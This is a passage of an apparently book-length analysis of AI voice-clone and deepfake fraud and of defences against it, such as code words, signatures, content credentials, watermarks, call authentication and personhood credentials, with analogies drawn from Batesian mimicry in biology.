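Practice would help with both problems. A family that uses its code word for every request for money will find it easier to remember in an emergency, though each use gives others another chance to overhear it. Changing the word after an emergency is easy.

### Arup and Ferrari

Two attempted frauds from 2024 show the difference between looking for more evidence and asking for something the fraudster doesn't have. The first is the Hong Kong video conference, whose victim Arshad identifies as the British engineering firm Arup. Seeing colleagues on the call ended the employee's doubts but added very little evidence, because fraudsters who can fake one colleague can fake the others with the same software.

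Bloomberg reported the second, an attempt on Ferrari that July. An executive received WhatsApp messages and then a phone call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller had a convincing southern Italian accent and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive had doubts and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, at which point the caller hung up.

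It was a good question because the answer was recent, came from a private conversation and was easy for the real Vigna. The two men had not agreed on anything in advance. A fraudster who had read all of Vigna's interviews would still have failed, but one with access to his messages might have succeeded. We can't tell from this one success how often such questions work, and companies are probably more likely to tell journalists about foiled attempts than about those that end in a loss.

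The personal questions that websites ask are much worse. "What was your first pet?" has the same answer every time, so it works like a password that friends know and strangers may find online. Joseph Bonneau and colleagues at Google reported in 2015 that an attacker could guess an English-speaking user's favourite food on the first try about 20 percent of the time, and that 40 percent of English-speaking users in the United States couldn't recall their answers. The Ferrari executive avoided both problems by making up his question on the spot.

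### When fraudsters provide the confirmation

Companies often require a second person to confirm a large payment. This works only if the fraudsters don't control the confirmation. Suppose two employees would each spot a fraud half the time. If they judge independently, 25 percent of attempts get past both. If the second trusts the first, 50 percent do, the same as with one employee.

In February 2026, fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Someone who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then phoned to confirm the instruction. Two people familiar with the matter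 told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice.

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives more detail, which it attributes to a seizure decree by a Milan court. The chairman didn't recognise the number as the chief executive's, but the message's tone and references persuaded him. It described a secret acquisition, which gave him a reason not to discuss it with anyone. The supposed lawyer then sent a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. The fraudsters also sent Fideuram's head of finance a WhatsApp message, posing as the company's chief executive and telling him to expect urgent and confidential requests from the chairman. When the chairman contacted him, each man's story seemed to confirm the other's.

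The voice was therefore only one part of the deception, and perhaps not the most important. If the chairman had never spoken to the lawyer before, any confident stranger might have been as convincing as a clone. The chairman could have tested the first message by calling the chief executive on the number he already had.

The first transfer left on the day the message arrived, and ten more followed within two days. According to Williams, Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, then warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious, but Reuters credits Fideuram with detecting the irregularities. If Williams is right, the warning came from a bank that the fraudsters hadn't contacted. By his figures, Fideuram got back €42.6 million from Hong Kong, Portuguese authorities or banks froze €13.1 million, and about €39.5 million is missing. Reuters' sources said that roughly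 €53 million was recovered and €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million of the total unexplained.

American prosecutors describe a very similar method in a case they announced on 5 November 2026. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that three people are charged with stealing about $129 million. They allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and the victims included hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a pet food company. An employee, often in accounting, would get an email about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the chief executive. The defendants then allegedly phoned or video-called the employee, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes his image. They told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, and one of the defendants was ready to impersonate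 that lawyer. Prosecutors say one defendant had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The accusations have not yet been tested in court.

Calling the lawyer verifies nothing if the fraudsters chose the lawyer and provided the number, even though it feels like a call-back because the employee makes the call and a second person confirms the story. The employee has to find the number independently, in the company's directory or an old contract, and the second approver has to look it up separately.

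Secrecy lets these frauds work on people who would normally ask a colleague. A company can prepare by telling staff that no genuine executive will ever forbid them to verify a payment. Staff can then treat an order to hide a transfer from the usual approvers as evidence of fraud, much as capuchins become suspicious of an alarm call given near contested food.

### Keys on a device

With a cryptographic key, the receiver doesn't have to judge whether a familiar voice or face is real. A bank customer's device, for example, creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays on the device or in the customer's encrypted backup, and the bank stores the public key. When the customer logs in, the bank sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. A thief who steals the bank's records gets only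 public keys, which can't produce signatures.

This also improves on the six-digit codes described earlier. A fraudster posing as the bank can ask a customer to read out her current code and use it within seconds. She can't read out a private key, because she never sees it. With passkeys, the common form of this technology for websites, the signed message also includes the address of the site she is visiting. If a fraudster lures her to a fake site and relays the bank's challenge, the signed message will contain the wrong address and the bank will reject it.

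A passkey takes an honest user hardly more work than unlocking a phone. It is less useful on an ordinary phone call, where a mother has no simple way to ask her daughter's device for a cryptographic signature.

A valid signature proves that the device approved something, but its owner may have approved it because somebody deceived her. For this reason, thieves who want cryptocurrency, which people control with private keys, often try to deceive the owner. Fortune (2026) describes a group of friends who took a man's savings through social engineering (manipulating people rather than breaking into systems) and had carried out other multimillion-dollar thefts in a similar way, according to prosecutors. At Fideuram, a key held by the chairman would have made little difference, since he really was the chairman and wanted the payments to go through. He needed a way to check the man who claimed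 to be his superior, and a signature from the chief executive's own device, covering the amount and the recipient, would have provided one.

People also lose phones, so every system of keys needs a way to replace them. A fraudster will choose the cheapest route, so if breaking the key would cost him millions and convincing the help desk would cost $50, he will call the help desk. If the help desk identifies customers by voice, or by the name of their first pet, a fraudster with a cloned voice can get in that way. The bank can prevent this by asking the customer to come to a branch with an identity card, or by waiting several days before it activates a new key and warning her on every device and address it already has for her. Both are a nuisance for someone who has just lost a phone, but shortening the wait would also help fraudsters.

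## Proof of origin and proof of personhood

A bank can check a digital signature from a customer's phone because the bank and the customer set up the key beforehand. Most people who receive a recording have arranged nothing with the speaker, and the operators of a website that gets a thousand sign-ups in a day know nothing about who made them. Engineers have designed two kinds of proof for these cases. A provenance mark identifies the source of a recording or call, and a personhood credential shows that an account belongs to one real person. Most of these proofs depend on digital signatures.

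### How a digital signature works

Suppose a broadcaster wants to sign a recorded interview. Its software reduces the file to a digest, a fixed-length number that changes completely if anyone alters even a fraction of a second of the sound. It then signs the digest, much as the bank customer's phone signs a challenge, and attaches the signature to the file. A listener's software recalculates the digest and checks that the signature matches it.

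RSA, one of the oldest methods, does this with remainders. The public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. The signature s for a digest h is

s = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The listener's software accepts the signature if

sᵉ mod n = h

If n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and the digest is 4, then 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The listener's software checks the signature by computing 16³, or 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. That matches the digest.

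A forger needs d, which anyone can calculate from the two prime numbers that multiply to give n. Here they are easy to see, 3 and 11, but in practice n often has 617 digits. In 2020, researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines, to split a 250-digit number into its primes, and the work grows steeply with length. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes quickly, so NIST published replacement methods in 2024. Nobody has published a practical shortcut for ordinary computers, though there is no proof that one is impossible.

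A phone can produce a signature in a few thousandths of a second. In the cheating condition, signing therefore takes honest signers almost no effort, while the cost of faking, c, is far higher than any forger could meet. Unlike a voice recording, a signature also doesn't help a forger make the next one.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed this exact file. A fraudster can clone a prime minister's voice and sign the recording with his own key, and the signature will be valid. The listener therefore needs to know whose key it is. Listeners usually learn this from a certificate, in which an organisation they already trust signs a statement linking the key to a name. Even then, the recording may mislead, because a broadcaster could unknowingly sign an interview with an impostor, and a thief who copied the broadcaster's key could sign anything.

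### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed records, called Content Credentials, that are attached to a photo, video or audio file. A camera can sign a file when it takes the picture, an editing program can add a signed note of each change, and an AI service can sign a statement that it generated the file. A recipient with the right software can see who signed each entry and whether the file has changed since.

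Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that can attach a signed record of origin to a photo, and Google's Pixel 10 phones attach one to the photos they take. Adobe's editing programs and OpenAI's image generator also write these records. Sound is further behind. The standard for the records covers audio files, but an ordinary phone call has no file to carry one.

A valid credential is good evidence of which device or company handled a file, but it doesn't prove that the content is real, because a camera can photograph a fake on a screen. A missing credential means very little, because most devices don't create credentials and many websites remove them when they compress an upload. The devices can also fail. Nikon withdrew its certificates in September 2025 after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it had not taken.

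### Watermarks in synthetic speech

A watermark is part of the sound, so it can survive when a website strips the file's metadata. Google's SynthID and Meta's AudioSeal make small changes to synthetic audio that listeners should not notice but a matching detector can find. AudioSeal uses two neural networks trained together, one to add the mark and one to find it. The second network checks each moment of a recording separately, so it can pick out a synthetic sentence inserted into a real speech.

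The company that runs the speech generator normally adds the watermark. Google puts SynthID in the output of its own models and said in 2025 that it had marked more than ten billion items across images, video, text and audio. Meta has published AudioSeal's code for anyone to use. No reliable figure exists for the share of synthetic speech that carries a watermark.

If a detector finds a watermark in a clip, the clip very probably came from a system that adds it. This doesn't make the clip a fraud, because patients who have lost their speech use such systems too. In tests, some kinds of compression, noise and re-encoding can weaken or erase audio watermarks. Someone could also add a watermark to a genuine recording to make it look synthetic.

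A fraudster can avoid watermarks by using software that doesn't add them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that users of some open-source generators can simply remove the watermarking step from the code.

### What a missing mark tells the receiver

Let m be the share of fakes that carry a watermark the receiver's software can detect. Real speech has no watermark, so when the software finds none, the odds that a clip is genuine go up by a factor of

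1 ÷ (1 − m)

If m, the share of fakes that carry a watermark, is 90 percent, the absence of a watermark multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by 10, which would be useful. But m has to be measured among the fakes a receiver is likely to hear, and fraudsters can choose tools that don't add watermarks. If only 5 percent of fraudulent clips have one, the factor is 1.05. So even if almost all synthetic speech carried a watermark, a parent could still learn almost nothing from its absence in a ransom call.

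Marks on genuine speech avoid this difficulty, because honest speakers want to show them and mimics can't easily forge them. Let g be the share of genuine recordings that carry a valid signature, and suppose one fake in 1,000 also carries one, perhaps made with a stolen key. The values of g below are invented.

| Share of genuine recordings with a signature (g) | A valid signature multiplies the odds of genuineness by | A missing signature multiplies them by |
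|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 990 | 0.01 |

A valid signature is strong evidence that a recording is genuine, even when few people sign. A missing signature is strong evidence of a fake only when almost every genuine recording has one, because otherwise the recording may come from an honest speaker who never signed. This makes adoption hard to start, since receivers have little reason to look for a signature that is usually missing, and speakers have little reason to sign if nobody looks.

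A single organisation can reach the last row of the table by itself. If a broadcaster signs everything it publishes and tells its audience so, any unsigned clip with its logo is suspicious from then on. A daughter can't promise her family that every call will be signed, because she may have to ring from a borrowed phone.

### Signed phone calls

Phone companies in the United States already sign calls under technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the Federal Communications Commission, describes the process. The company that puts a call onto the network writes a short record containing the caller's number and a grade, signs it and sends it with the call. The receiving company looks up the public key, checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call.

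The grade shows how much the signing company knows about the caller. An A means the company can identify its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. It gives a C when it has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad.

The signature covers the caller's number, not the voice. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice while calling from his own number still qualifies for an A. Del Mastro's call came from a number she didn't know, so a signature could at most have confirmed that the caller was using his own phone line. The system does help when a caller fakes both a relative's number and voice, because no honest phone company would give that call an A.

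Phone companies often give the wrong grade, though. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls (automated calls with a recorded message) with faked numbers and a clone of President Biden's voice. The signatures were valid, but Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that it was entitled to use the numbers. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of these calls had an A or a B.

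Coverage is also incomplete, because the system works only on internet-based phone networks. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, reports that 54.8 percent of calls still had a signature when they reached the receiving phone company, the highest share so far. The GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) gives 2025 figures of 85 percent for calls between the largest American carriers but only 17.5 percent for calls between smaller ones. Genuine calls therefore still often lack a signature.

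The August figures also give a rough idea of how well an A distinguishes ordinary calls from robocalls. TransNexus classed 3.2 percent of all calls as robocalls, compared with 1.6 percent of calls with an A. An ordinary call was therefore about twice as likely as a robocall to have an A, which is a weak likelihood ratio for a system whose signatures are practically impossible to forge. But a robocall isn't necessarily fraudulent or from a faked number, so the ratio might be better or worse for the calls that matter most.

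The cheating condition helps explain the difference. A dishonest caller doesn't need to break the cryptography if he can find a phone company that will vouch for him, and such a company has had little to fear. On its own initiative, the body that governs the system has never permanently withdrawn a company's right to sign calls, except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data, though it has done so after FCC enforcement actions.

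In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules for each grade, quarterly reports on enforcement, and closer checks on companies that relay calls. It also asked whether ten business days would be long enough to review evidence of wrongdoing and act on it. These changes would raise the chance of getting caught, q, and the penalty, F, without changing how the signatures work.

### What European law now requires

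Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, so that this content can be detected as artificial. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also label them clearly, and users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers four more months to start marking the output of systems already on the market when the duties began (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). That extension ended on 2 December. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

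The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies practical guidance on meeting these duties. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith describes it as now formally adequate. One part covers how providers should mark and detect synthetic content, and the other covers how to label deepfakes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the final code drops some of the first draft's prescriptions but gives more technical detail.

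Ball objects that a mark only software can read does nothing for somebody who receives a marked image in a group chat and has no detector. Phone makers and messaging apps could solve this by checking for marks automatically. Getting fraudsters to use marks is much harder. A fine may persuade a company that sells cloned voices to mark them, but it won't worry somebody who runs free software on his own laptop and is already breaking the law. If marking makes commercial services riskier for fraudsters, they can switch to free software at almost no cost, so c barely changes.

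The law should still help with synthetic content that nobody made to deceive, such as a joke that people later share as news. Its maker had no reason to avoid the mark, and a news site could detect it.

### One credential per person

A website that wants to keep out fake accounts may often need to know only that each account belongs to a different human being, not who that person is. Adler and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed personhood credentials for this purpose. Their scheme relies on AI being unable to appear in person or forge good cryptography.

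An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not had a credential from it before. It then certifies a secret key on her phone. The credential has to meet two requirements:

1. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and checks from time to time that the original holder still has it.
2. The holder can use it under a different pseudonym at each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can connect these pseudonyms, even if they work together.

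It may seem impossible to count people without identifying them. One way to do it is to have the holder's phone calculate

pseudonym = f(K, name of the website)

where K is her secret key and f is a mixing function like the one in the challenge-and-response system. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the same website, so the site notices if she tries to open a second account. On another site her pseudonym looks completely different, and nobody without K can tell that the two belong together.

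She also has to show that the issuer certified her key. If she sent the certificate itself, websites could use it to track her, so her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If ten million people have enrolled, the website learns that she is one of the ten million and hasn't registered there before.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can shut somebody out of the internet. If a website accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, a person can open up to five accounts. This gives users a choice, and five is still far fewer than the thousands of accounts one person can control today.

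A personhood credential does not show who the holder is. Fraudsters can get one honestly because they are real people, and a romance fraudster could let a chatbot run his only verified dating profile. But he could no longer run a thousand profiles at once, and he would have trouble coming back after the site banned him.

### Three ways to enrol

Enrolling people in person shows that they are alive and human, but a clerk can't remember every face, so someone could enrol twice. In 2008, the computer scientists Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss suggested having everybody who wants a credential attend a gathering at the same hour, since nobody can be in two places at once. This requires no documents or biometric data, but people have to turn up regularly, and the organisers of one gathering could invent attendees unless outsiders come to watch.

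Government identity is the easiest route to proof of personhood where good records exist. A state could offer one credential for each tax number, and British Columbia already issues something similar. A passport also works as indirect evidence, because the holder had to pass checks to get it. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option* describes a pilot in four countries that let people add a chipped passport to their digital identity without an iris scan. An issuer that relies on passports has to watch for dual nationals, who may hold two.

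World, formerly Worldcoin, scans irises instead. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded the project. Its scanner is a metal sphere called the Orb. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the iris pattern into a code and checks that nobody with that code has enrolled before. The company says the Orb then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy. World's app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

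Checking for duplicates requires a far more accurate biometric than checking whether a caller is a particular customer. If two different people match by mistake with probability ε, and N people have already enrolled, an honest newcomer gets through with probability

(1 − ε)ᴺ

Suppose N is ten million. At the NIST limit of one false match in 10,000, a newcomer would match about 1,000 strangers and almost never get in. To turn away only 1 percent of honest newcomers, the system needs a false match rate of about one in a billion. Irises vary enough to make this rate plausible, but voice matching is nowhere near that accurate.

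### A badge for video calls

World also sells a tool for the video-meeting service Zoom. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the tool compares three images of a participant: the Orb's photograph, a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge reading "Human" appears on the participant's picture for everyone to see.

This does more than an ordinary personhood credential. An impostor using a digital copy of the finance director's face could have his own credential, but the face on the screen wouldn't match the one the Orb photographed. A colleague who knows the director would therefore have good reason to trust the badge, but it is less useful to someone who has never seen the director. One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days, so on a later call the badge may only show that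 an earlier check succeeded.

Torpey points out that some of the first firms to try the tool, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital currency. Their interest is therefore weak evidence of how useful other companies will find the tool. No bank had been named as a customer when it went on general sale in October 2026.

### The price of another identity

Without personhood credentials, websites often ask new users for a phone number and text them a code. Dealers with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* indexes what the dealers charged over the year to July 2025. The table combines the index's average price for five countries with an invented example, in which somebody opens 10,000 accounts and each earns 50 cents before the website closes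 it.

| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification | Cost of 10,000 | Result if each account earns $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 | loses $44,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 | loses $27,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 | makes $2,400 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 | makes $4,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 | makes $4,200 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. A comparison between countries can't prove this, but it makes sense, because fake accounts should be more expensive where phone numbers are harder to get. A genuine user needs only one number and usually has it already, while someone creating 10,000 fake accounts has to pay for each one.

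A low price doesn't always buy a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts succeeded with one large dealer and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference depended on whether the dealer used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which websites can often recognise. If both dealers charged 26 cents, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second. At $1.24, the American profit in the table becomes a loss, so a website can deter some cheats by rejecting virtual numbers.

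Fraudsters can register fake accounts in a cheaper country if the website doesn't show users where an account comes from. On WhatsApp and Telegram, the phone number reveals the country. In the 30 days before a national election, the price of fake accounts registered in the country holding it rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most readers noticing its origin.

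A personhood credential would make an extra identity harder to get by requiring another person, not just another SIM card. Charging a fee for each account would also make fake ones more expensive, but honest users would have to pay too, and the poorest would find it hardest. A credential can make a second account very hard to get while keeping the first one free.

### Buying and renting credentials

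The price of a second identity depends on what people charge for theirs. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that buyers in China were getting iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. Worldcoin replied that people were selling verified accounts rather than iris scans. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* adds that the company had detected several hundred cases of fraud, and that the original report did not establish whether the scans for sale were genuine.

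If a credential costs about $30, 10,000 of them would cost $300,000, compared with $2,600 for the American phone verifications. That would end the scheme in the table, but it wouldn't stop a romance fraudster who expects to take $10,000 from a single victim.

A cheat can also spread the cost of a credential over many websites. Dealers already use one SIM card to open accounts on hundreds of platforms, and someone with a bought credential could do the same. A $30 credential used on 300 websites costs ten cents per account, which is what a British phone verification costs now. Each website would still limit each person to one account, so 10,000 accounts there would need 10,000 people, but a dealer who supplies many websites could sell each account cheaply.

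The price of a credential might change a great deal if many websites required one. Buyers would want credentials more, and sellers would have more to lose by giving up the only one they could get, but many more people would have one to sell. Accounts that have passed identity checks are already on the market. *SecuritySnack*, from the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language shop advertising TikTok accounts already verified under China's real-name rules, though an advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work.

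Regular checks make selling a credential harder. World can ask for a new selfie and compare it with the Orb's photograph, so a buyer needs the seller's face each time. The seller could instead rent out the credential and take a selfie whenever the buyer asks. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people would pass the checks and then hand their accounts to bots. Similar businesses already solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, for a fraction of a cent each. Frequent checks would raise the rent because the seller would have to be available, but they would also annoy honest users.

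### Theft and false enrolment

A thief who takes over somebody's phone may be able to use her credential until she cancels it. If she can replace it easily, the stolen one is worth little because it will soon stop working. But if replacement is too easy, people can sell their credential, report it stolen and get another. The issuer has to make sure the old credential stops working everywhere, without being able to see where its owner has used it.

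A dishonest issuer would be a bigger problem. It could invent a million people and certify a key for each, and every credential would pass the cryptographic check. This is the same weakness that let Lingo give an A to faked numbers. The fraud may also be harder to discover here, because the privacy rules prevent anyone from tracing how people use their credentials. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. Websites could also stop accepting credentials from an issuer whose users cause unusual trouble, though this would shut out its honest users as well.

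### Exclusion and privacy

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to a figure Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees often find it hard to get or keep one. Government credentials would leave out many of these people. Iris scans don't require a document, but people need a scanner nearby, and a hostile government could ban the scanners or refuse credentials to its critics. Having several issuers helps only if people can reach more than one.

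Even people who could get a credential may not want one. If most users of a website have one, others may treat anybody without one as a bot or a liar, just as they may distrust a recording without a signature. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional for some features of a service. This protects people who don't want one, but it also makes it easier for bots to use the service.

The zero-knowledge proof protects people's privacy when they use a credential, but not when they enrol. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because the company had obtained consent by offering people digital currency. The Philippine privacy regulator stopped the project that October for a similar reason. Hong Kong's regulator had stopped it in 2024, after finding that it collected face and iris images unnecessarily. These objections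 concern how one organisation collected its data, and a credential based on existing passports might avoid them. But any system that uses irises relies on something people can't replace, unlike a passport number.

A limit of one account per credential stops a cheat from coming back, but it also applies to people who have done nothing wrong. Today, if a website closes someone's account by mistake, she can usually open another with a new email address. Under the limit, she would have to persuade the website's operators that they had made a mistake.

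## Whether cheap fakes destroy trust in recordings and calls

Few callers can yet prove who they are with a signature or a credential, so most people judge a call by how the voice sounds and how often such calls are genuine. Every fake call lowers the share that are genuine, so even families no fraudster has called have less reason to trust a call. Biologists have studied a similar effect in harmless animals that look like dangerous ones.

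### When mimics become common

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species gains protection from predators by resembling a poisonous or otherwise defended one. Some kingsnakes, for example, have coloured rings like those of venomous coral snakes. The coral snake is the model, the kingsnake is the mimic, and the predator is the receiver.

How well this works should depend on how many ringed snakes are harmless. Let m be the share of mimics among them, V the value of a meal to the predator, and H the harm it suffers by attacking a model. If it can't tell the two apart, attacking pays on average when

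m > H ÷ (V + H)

If a bite does as much harm as a meal does good, the predator should attack once mimics make up more than half of the ringed snakes. If a bite does 99 times as much harm, it should wait until mimics make up more than 99 percent. The same rule applies to responding to emergency calls.

The biologist David Pfennig and colleagues tested whether the rings protect kingsnakes only where predators also meet coral snakes. They put out replica snakes, a third of which had rings. Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, reports that in Arizona the ringed replicas received about 13 percent of the attacks inside the coral snake's range and about 50 percent outside it.

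In *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018) compared two places where a probably toxic tropical butterfly lives alongside another that is probably its harmless mimic. At each site they set out 500 paper replicas of each butterfly, with plasticine bodies that recorded birds' beak marks, and checked them for four days. They also set out 500 replicas of an edible butterfly for comparison.

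| | Costa Rica | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Models recorded for each mimic | 1.6 | 84 |
| Replicas of the model attacked | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Replicas of the mimic attacked | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Replicas of the edible butterfly attacked | 10.4% | 3.4% |

In Costa Rica, where mimics were common, looking like the model gave the mimic no visible protection. In Ecuador, where mimics were rare, birds attacked the mimic and the model at similarly low rates. This fits the theory, but other causes are possible because the sites also differ in their birds and in the other food available, and the Ecuadorian figures for model and mimic rest on only 19 attacks.

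The Costa Rican birds still mostly avoided the model, so they could evidently tell it from the mimic. The white on the two butterflies' wings differs slightly, and birds benefit from learning the difference when mimics are common. The mimics therefore lost their protection as they became common, while the model kept most of its own. Good voice clones do more damage because they differ so little from real voices that listeners who become wary of fraudsters also trust genuine callers less.

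There is no fixed share of mimics at which mimicry fails. Mimics made up 38 percent of the two species in Costa Rica, but in a 1960 experiment with caged starlings, mimics kept some protection at 60 percent. A simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* suggests that the number of models matters more than the ratio, because in many experiments adding mimics meant removing models. But for a parent who judges one call at a time, the share of fakes is what matters.

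Longer field records are harder to interpret. Shine, Brown and Goiran surveyed a harmless sea snake in New Caledonia for 18 years (*Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, 2022). Most are black, but some have bands like those of venomous species nearby. When one colour was unusually common, its share tended to fall the next year. Shine and his co-authors attribute this to mimicry, but black snakes, which don't seem to mimic anything, showed the same pattern. Chance could also explain some of it, since a more ordinary count usually follows an unusually high one.

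The harm from a mistake also affects how good a copy has to be. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, had 30 people play predators on a computer. Players saw blue and yellow patterns and won a point for attacking a mimic. Attacking the model it copied lost them a point and gave them either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration, depending on their group. Players who risked a shock spared less accurate mimics than players who risked only a vibration. Evidence from real predators is mixed. In one experiment with great tits, the effect went in the expected direction but could have been due to chance. If people behave on the phone as they did in this game, a parent afraid of ignoring a real emergency will accept a poorer voice clone.

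The rule also suggests which calls people will stop trusting first. In the earlier examples, helping a stranded spouse stops making sense once about one call in 100 is fake, but paying a ransom makes sense until about 99 in 100 are. Fraudsters who invent emergencies are therefore using the kind of call that people should stop trusting last.

### How much information a voice carries

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes harm knowledge by reducing the information that videos carry. Fallis builds on an account by another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, who measures the information a signal carries about a state of the world as

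information = log₂ [P(state given signal) ÷ P(state)]

A signal carries one bit of information in favour of a state if it doubles that state's probability, and none if it leaves the probability unchanged.

Suppose that 90 percent of callers who claim to be a woman's daughter really are, and that the daughter's own voice matches the mother's memory of it 99 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such callers, 900 are genuine and 891 of those match. If impostors match 1 percent of the time, only one of the 100 impostors does too. A match then raises the probability that the caller is the daughter from 90 to 99.9 percent, and carries

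log₂ (0.999 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits

If impostors with clones match 80 percent of the time, 80 of them pass. A match now raises the probability that the caller is the daughter only to 91.8 percent, and carries about 0.03 bits of information. Her voice has lost about four-fifths of its information, although she sounds the same as before. Fallis would expect this, because a venomous snake's colours become less informative when a harmless snake copies them, even if the venomous snake hasn't changed.

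The loss is only 0.12 bits because the mother had little doubt to begin with, so even a perfect signal could have given her only 0.15 bits. But the chance that a caller with the right voice is an impostor has risen from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 12. The loss in bits is much larger when genuine calls are rare. If only one ransom call in 1,000 is real, a matching voice used to provide about 6.5 bits and now provides 0.3.

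The measure also doesn't include the stakes, so it gives the same result whether the caller wants a recipe or the family's savings. A listener deciding whether to keep trusting voices needs to consider both the information and the stakes.

### Four reasons for optimism, four years on

In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, the philosophers Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in photographs and videos, but deny that this is a serious threat. If most fakes showed cats doing funny things, people could keep trusting videos even if fakes outnumbered real ones, because false beliefs about cats do little harm. Fakes are dangerous only if they are both common and harmful. Atencia-Linares and Artiga expected four mechanisms known from animal signalling to prevent that: common interest, indices, the resources faking takes, and punishment.

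Their argument that deepfakes are hard to make has weakened the most. In 2022 they could say that a convincing one still required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, a lot of time, and plenty of high-quality footage. They conceded that a signal might lose its force if fakes became as easy to make as honest signals. Voice cloning has nearly reached that point, since it now takes only half a minute of audio and free software on a laptop.

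Recordings serve as indices because cameras and microphones work automatically, which limits how far the person recording can alter what they capture. This still protects the person who makes the recording. A mother who films her daughter at a birthday party knows that the voice in the video is real. Anyone who gets the file from somebody else has to trust that person or check a digital signature.

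Common interest encourages honesty as much as it did before. A host who lets a flat and a guest who books it both want accurate pictures, and a family wants to recognise its members. But a fraudster doesn't share that interest, and the demand for realism that led to better cameras now also leads companies to make synthetic voices more lifelike. The remaining safeguard is punishment. Atencia-Linares and Artiga give the example of journalists and scientists, who face severe penalties for manipulating images, but a caller from an unknown number has no comparable career at risk.

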